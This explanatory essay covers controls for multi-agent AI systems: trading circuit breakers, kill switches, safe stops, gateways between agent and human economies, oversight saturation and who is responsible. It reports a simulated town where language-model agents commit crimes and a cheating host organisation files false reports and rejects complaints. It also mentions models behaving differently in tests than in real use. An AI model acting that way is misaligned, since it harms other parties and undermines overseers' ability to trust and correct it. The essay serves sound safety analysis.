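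The rule blocks trades outside a band around a reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either side of the reference price for large companies and 10% for most others. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the rule's full text.

A large company's share with a reference price of $100 has a price band of $95 to $105. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and nobody takes it, the share enters a "limit state", and traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel everything on offer at that price. If they do, trading continues with a new band; otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause. Traders can still post bids and offers during the pause, but no trades take place until the exchange reopens the share. The exchange may extend the pause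 by another five minutes, according to the summary on the LULD Plan website.

The band pauses trading when a share falls too fast for people to handle, but people have to deal with slower falls themselves because the band moves with the market. The reference price changes once the five-minute average has moved by at least 1%, and each new reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. If a $100 share falls steadily by $1 a minute, its price is about $2.50 below the five-minute average and perhaps $3.50 below the reference price, which lags behind the average. That is still inside the band, so the share could fall to $80 in 20 minutes without a pause.

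A pause works by letting slower participants return, as buyers did after the five-second pause in 2010. *Critical Market Crashes* (2003) describes the usual argument for longer halts, which is that they give brokers time to contact clients for new instructions or more money.

But a pause can't make anyone buy. If the exchange reopens the share and there are no bids at all, the new reference price is the edge of the band where trading stopped. In the example, that is $95, so the new band runs from $90.25 to $99.75. If buyers stay away every time, the lower limit in the *n*th round is

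100 × 0.95ⁿ dollars.

The price falls below $50 in the fourteenth round, after 13 pauses and at least 68 minutes. That is much better than in 2010, when some shares fell to a penny within minutes, but the extra hour helps only if somebody with money decides the price is too low. In a market of similar agents that have all read the same bad news, a five-minute pause might not bring any buyers back.

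The rules for overnight trading, due to start on 6 December 2026, deal with this problem differently. A share that closed at $100 and was still at $100 in the evening can trade only between $80 and $120 from 9 pm to 4 am. Reaching either limit doesn't trigger a pause. If the band interferes with normal pricing, the exchange can halt trading in the share for the rest of the night. In its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC reasoned that trading would then resume in a session that probably had more buyers and sellers. A five-minute pause at 3 am would probably attract few of them.

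### Whether halts calm a market

The exchanges' filing cites studies by the exchanges and by SEC economists, which found that the daytime bands reduced volatility. The exchanges run the scheme and have an interest in defending it, but some of the evidence comes from the SEC.

The main worry is a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being trapped by a halt rush to sell as the price nears the limit, which pushes it there. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that some earlier simulations found that price limits spread volatility into later trading, while another study found that limits on falling prices worked well and had no such effect. Traders should fear being trapped less when a pause lasts five or ten minutes than when it can last until the next day, so results from markets with daily limits may exaggerate the problem for the US scheme.

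*Critical Market Crashes* adds that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers during the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence that breakers cause harm, because countries with volatile markets may be more likely to adopt them. But it suggests that a trading halt cannot prevent a fall that builds over several days.

The evidence favours short automatic pauses in trading when prices move suddenly. They look promising for agents too, since a circuit breaker on the agents' combined trading cut the worst falls by about a third in Kohli's simulation of automated wealth management. None of this evidence comes from a real market dominated by language-model agents, and such agents might learn to anticipate the threshold that triggers a pause.

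### Kill functions and safe stops

Trading firms also need their own limits. EU rules on algorithmic trading require each firm to check the price and size of its orders before sending them, and to have a kill function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes.

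Checks of this kind are good at catching absurd orders, such as an offer to sell a book about flies for $23 million. They are less useful when a harmful order is deliberate. The mutual fund company in the 2010 crash meant to sell 75,000 contracts, so a check for typing errors would not have flagged the order.

A kill function cancels a firm's orders, but the firm still owns whatever its program has bought and may have to sell it by hand in a falling market. Switching off a program that is still buying can also deepen the fall, as happened with individual shares in 2010.

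Trains are much easier to stop safely. When a train halts between stations, the signalling system keeps other trains away from it. Passengers may eventually need rescuing, but the operator usually has time to work out how.

A fleet of robotaxis is closer to a market. One car that pulls over and parks is fairly safe, but a hundred cars that stop wherever they are can block junctions, as Waymo's did during San Francisco's power cut, and could delay an ambulance. The cars therefore need a way to clear the junction and park even when they cannot reach the control centre.

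Halting a whole market stops both buying and selling, which avoids one problem with stopping a single firm. But someone who needs cash that afternoon can't sell, and traders may move their selling to a related market that is still open. Designers of agent systems face the same choice on a smaller scale. If an agent stops after charging a customer but before ordering the goods, the customer is worse off than if the agent had finished the job or never started, so a stop button should complete or reverse any half-finished transaction.

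### Gateways between two economies

Tomašev and colleagues propose a separate currency for agents, which would contain a failure at the boundary of the agents' economy instead of stopping the agents inside it. They suggest that the currency could also buy a limited budget of computing power or real-world actions, and that people might oversee some exchanges of it for ordinary money.

Suppose agents hold tokens worth £100 million and the operator exchanges no more than £1 million a day for pounds. If the tokens lose 90% of their value in an hour, the agents can't sell them all that afternoon, and people at the gateway have time to investigate. The owners have still lost £90 million on paper. The limit slows the spread of the crisis to other markets, but does little for people who were counting on the tokens as savings.

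A gateway could also have its own magnet effect. Agents that expect it to close have a reason to change their money early, and similar agents may all decide to do so at once. A fixed daily limit, announced in advance, seems safer than a gateway that closes when someone becomes alarmed, although agents might still compete for places in the queue.

Testing in isolation keeps unsafe agents from reaching the gateway. It is most useful for failures that arise when agents interact with one another, which a sealed test can reproduce. It is a poor guide to how agents will treat people, because the test involves no real customers or money. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

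A more serious objection to isolation is that it stops working once much of the economy depends on the agents. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the degree of insulation depends on how large a share of economic activity passes through the agent economy. A manufacturer that buys 5% of its parts through agents can phone another supplier if the gateway closes, but if it and its competitors buy 80% of their parts that way, closing the gateway stops their factories.

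An operator would then hesitate to close the gateway in the crisis it was built for. Companies could keep some suppliers and staff outside the agent economy as a reserve, but each would save money by cutting its own reserve while hoping that others kept theirs. Regulators might have to require these reserves, much as they require banks to hold more capital than the banks would choose to.

### Rules enforced between agents

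A gateway does not protect the agents inside, or their owners, from one another. One way to protect them is to check every action at the moment it would affect another agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in a simulated town.

The town had ten language-model agents, all running on the same Grok model. In each simulated hour, every agent took a turn using some of its 39 tools, which let it talk, work, vote and recharge its energy. Four of the tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers modelled the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of Grok agents became extremely violent and lost all ten agents within four days. They chose Grok as a worst case because of that result.

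The study compared preventing crimes with punishing them. Under prevention, the system blocked any attempt to use a crime tool. Under punishment, it allowed the crime, but another agent could report it, and the offender was penalized if the report was proven. In one version of punishment, proof depended on chance, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics. In the other, the system kept a signed record of every action, so it could prove any true report.

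Over five runs of three simulated days, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with uncertain punishment, 260 with certain punishment and none with prevention. Punishment had little chance to work because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. When the researchers let agents report from anywhere, in shorter runs, 92% of reports were proved with the signed record and 42% without it. Crimes fell from 154 to 118.

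Most of the remaining crime came from one agent, Anchor, which was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict". It received 54 of the 57 penalties in those shorter runs and kept committing crimes. When penalised agents committed another crime, half the time they did so within about an hour of the penalty. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it was not, so punishment may have deterred agents that had not been told to cause trouble. However, agents were also told in their prompts how likely proof was, and that information alone could have caused the difference.

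The incentives against crime were also weak. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost the offender 210. If every report were proven, the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if agents reported more than 38% of crimes (80/210). They reported about a third. Reports of intimidation were proven in only 48.6% of cases, which raised the required reporting rate to 78%. A larger penalty would have lowered that threshold, but it might not have changed the behavior of Anchor, which treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

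Prevention is weak in a different way, because it stops only what somebody has listed. In an earlier set of runs, some towns allowed a limited number of each crime. When agents in one of these towns used up their allowance of intimidation, they moved on to punching. One of the first three towns with a complete ban still collapsed, because its agents stopped recharging and ran out of energy.

Price collusion would be hard to prevent this way. Setting a price of 4 is a permitted action, and a rule against it would also stop honest sellers with high costs from charging that price. Misleading messages sent through an ordinary chat tool would be hard to prevent for the same reason.

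The last experiment compared central and shared checking, with the agents divided among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the system, checked every action and judged every report. In others, each organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action went ahead only if both of the other organisations accepted it. In both versions, the same organisation (the host in the central one) sometimes cheated by letting its own agents commit crimes and filing false reports against others. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

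| Who checked the rules | Crimes committed | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints about its own agents. The other organisations' agents complained more on the second day than on the first, and none proposed removing the host's agents from the town. Agents can't be relied on to notice that the authority above them is corrupt, at least in runs this short.

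These results follow almost directly from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. They also created the protocol that the experiment favours, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their runs. The study used one model, and the agents could not attack the protocol itself.

A shared record could fail in ways the study didn't test. Any organisation could block a rival's legitimate actions by refusing to accept them, and two dishonest organisations could agree to uphold false reports against the third. For a closed environment with one trustworthy owner, a central check is simpler and worked just as well in the experiment. A shared record is worth the added complexity when the agents have several owners who don't trust whoever runs the platform.

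### What a human supervisor can do

People are the slowest form of control, and some failures leave them no time at all:

| Process | Time from start to finish | Could a person step in? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ultrafast share crashes | 0.025 seconds | No |
| Limit state before a trading pause | 15 seconds | Only if already watching |
| Trading pause | 5 minutes | Yes, if somebody is on duty |
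| Kuala Lumpur, from train 40's breakdown to the collision | 12 minutes | Yes, but staff misjudged where the train was |
| Price spiral of the book about flies | Several weeks | Yes |

A person who takes a second to react is 40 times too slow for the first of these. But the Kuala Lumpur collision shows that time alone isn't enough, since the control centre was already dealing with the broken train.

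Staying alert is also hard when automation rarely fails. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. They missed many more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did well. This suggests that people can monitor reliable automation well in short sessions if they have no other work, but few companies will pay someone to do only that.

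The same problem contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier. Its safety driver, who was there to take over in such a situation, had been looking at a phone.

Office work with agents creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose a hundred agents each take one action a minute, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. In eight hours they take 48,000 actions, about five of them harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in that time, so checking everything would take 50 reviewers. Each would see a harmful action about once every ten working days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones.

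Software can flag suspicious actions, which greatly reduces the reviewer's workload. But if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises about 480 false alarms a day alongside the five real ones. The reviewer can check that many, but will be tempted to dismiss the real alarms too, because about 99% of all alarms are false.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government and published in August 2026. They argue that oversight should shift towards limits built into the system and controls that can grow with the number of agents.

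People can still set the limits, investigate when a limit stops the system, and decide when it may restart. British rules for restarting unattended trains divide the work this way, with the machine monitoring continuously and a person making a decision once the train has stopped. A narrow, clearly assigned job like this should also reduce the temptation to leave a problem to someone else, as naming a safety lead did in teams of agents.

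### Who is responsible

The Australian report sorts deployments by how much authority the agents' owners share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties and there is no central authority.

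Whether one operator controls the whole system often matters more for stopping a failure than whether people are present. Ocado can halt every robot on its grid, where nobody works, but a shop in a market full of human customers can't switch off a rival's pricing agent. The US price bands are a working example of rules shared by separate operators. Competing exchanges agreed on them, the SEC approved them, and every venue that trades the shares has to follow them.

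A company can misjudge which kind of system it has. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer-service agent may appear to be under one company's control until a customer sends their own agent to talk to it. The system then includes a second agent that the company can't inspect, retrain or stop. When they wrote their report, the organisations they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, so there is still time to settle who is responsible before such encounters become routine.

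Finance may need answers sooner. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that trading agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

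Breeden also asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She thought it unlikely that a person could approve every action an agent takes. She said regulators and industry still have to settle questions about payments, including who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent transactions.

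Reporting for Reuters, Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. The speech itself is more cautious, saying that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed" and proposing no specific rule. Two months earlier, the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

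A market-wide kill switch would also need someone with the authority to use it. A firm can cancel its own orders and an exchange can halt the shares it lists, but agents running on the same model may trade on many exchanges in several countries. Whoever held that authority would have to decide within seconds, on incomplete information, whether the model was faulty or the bad news was real.
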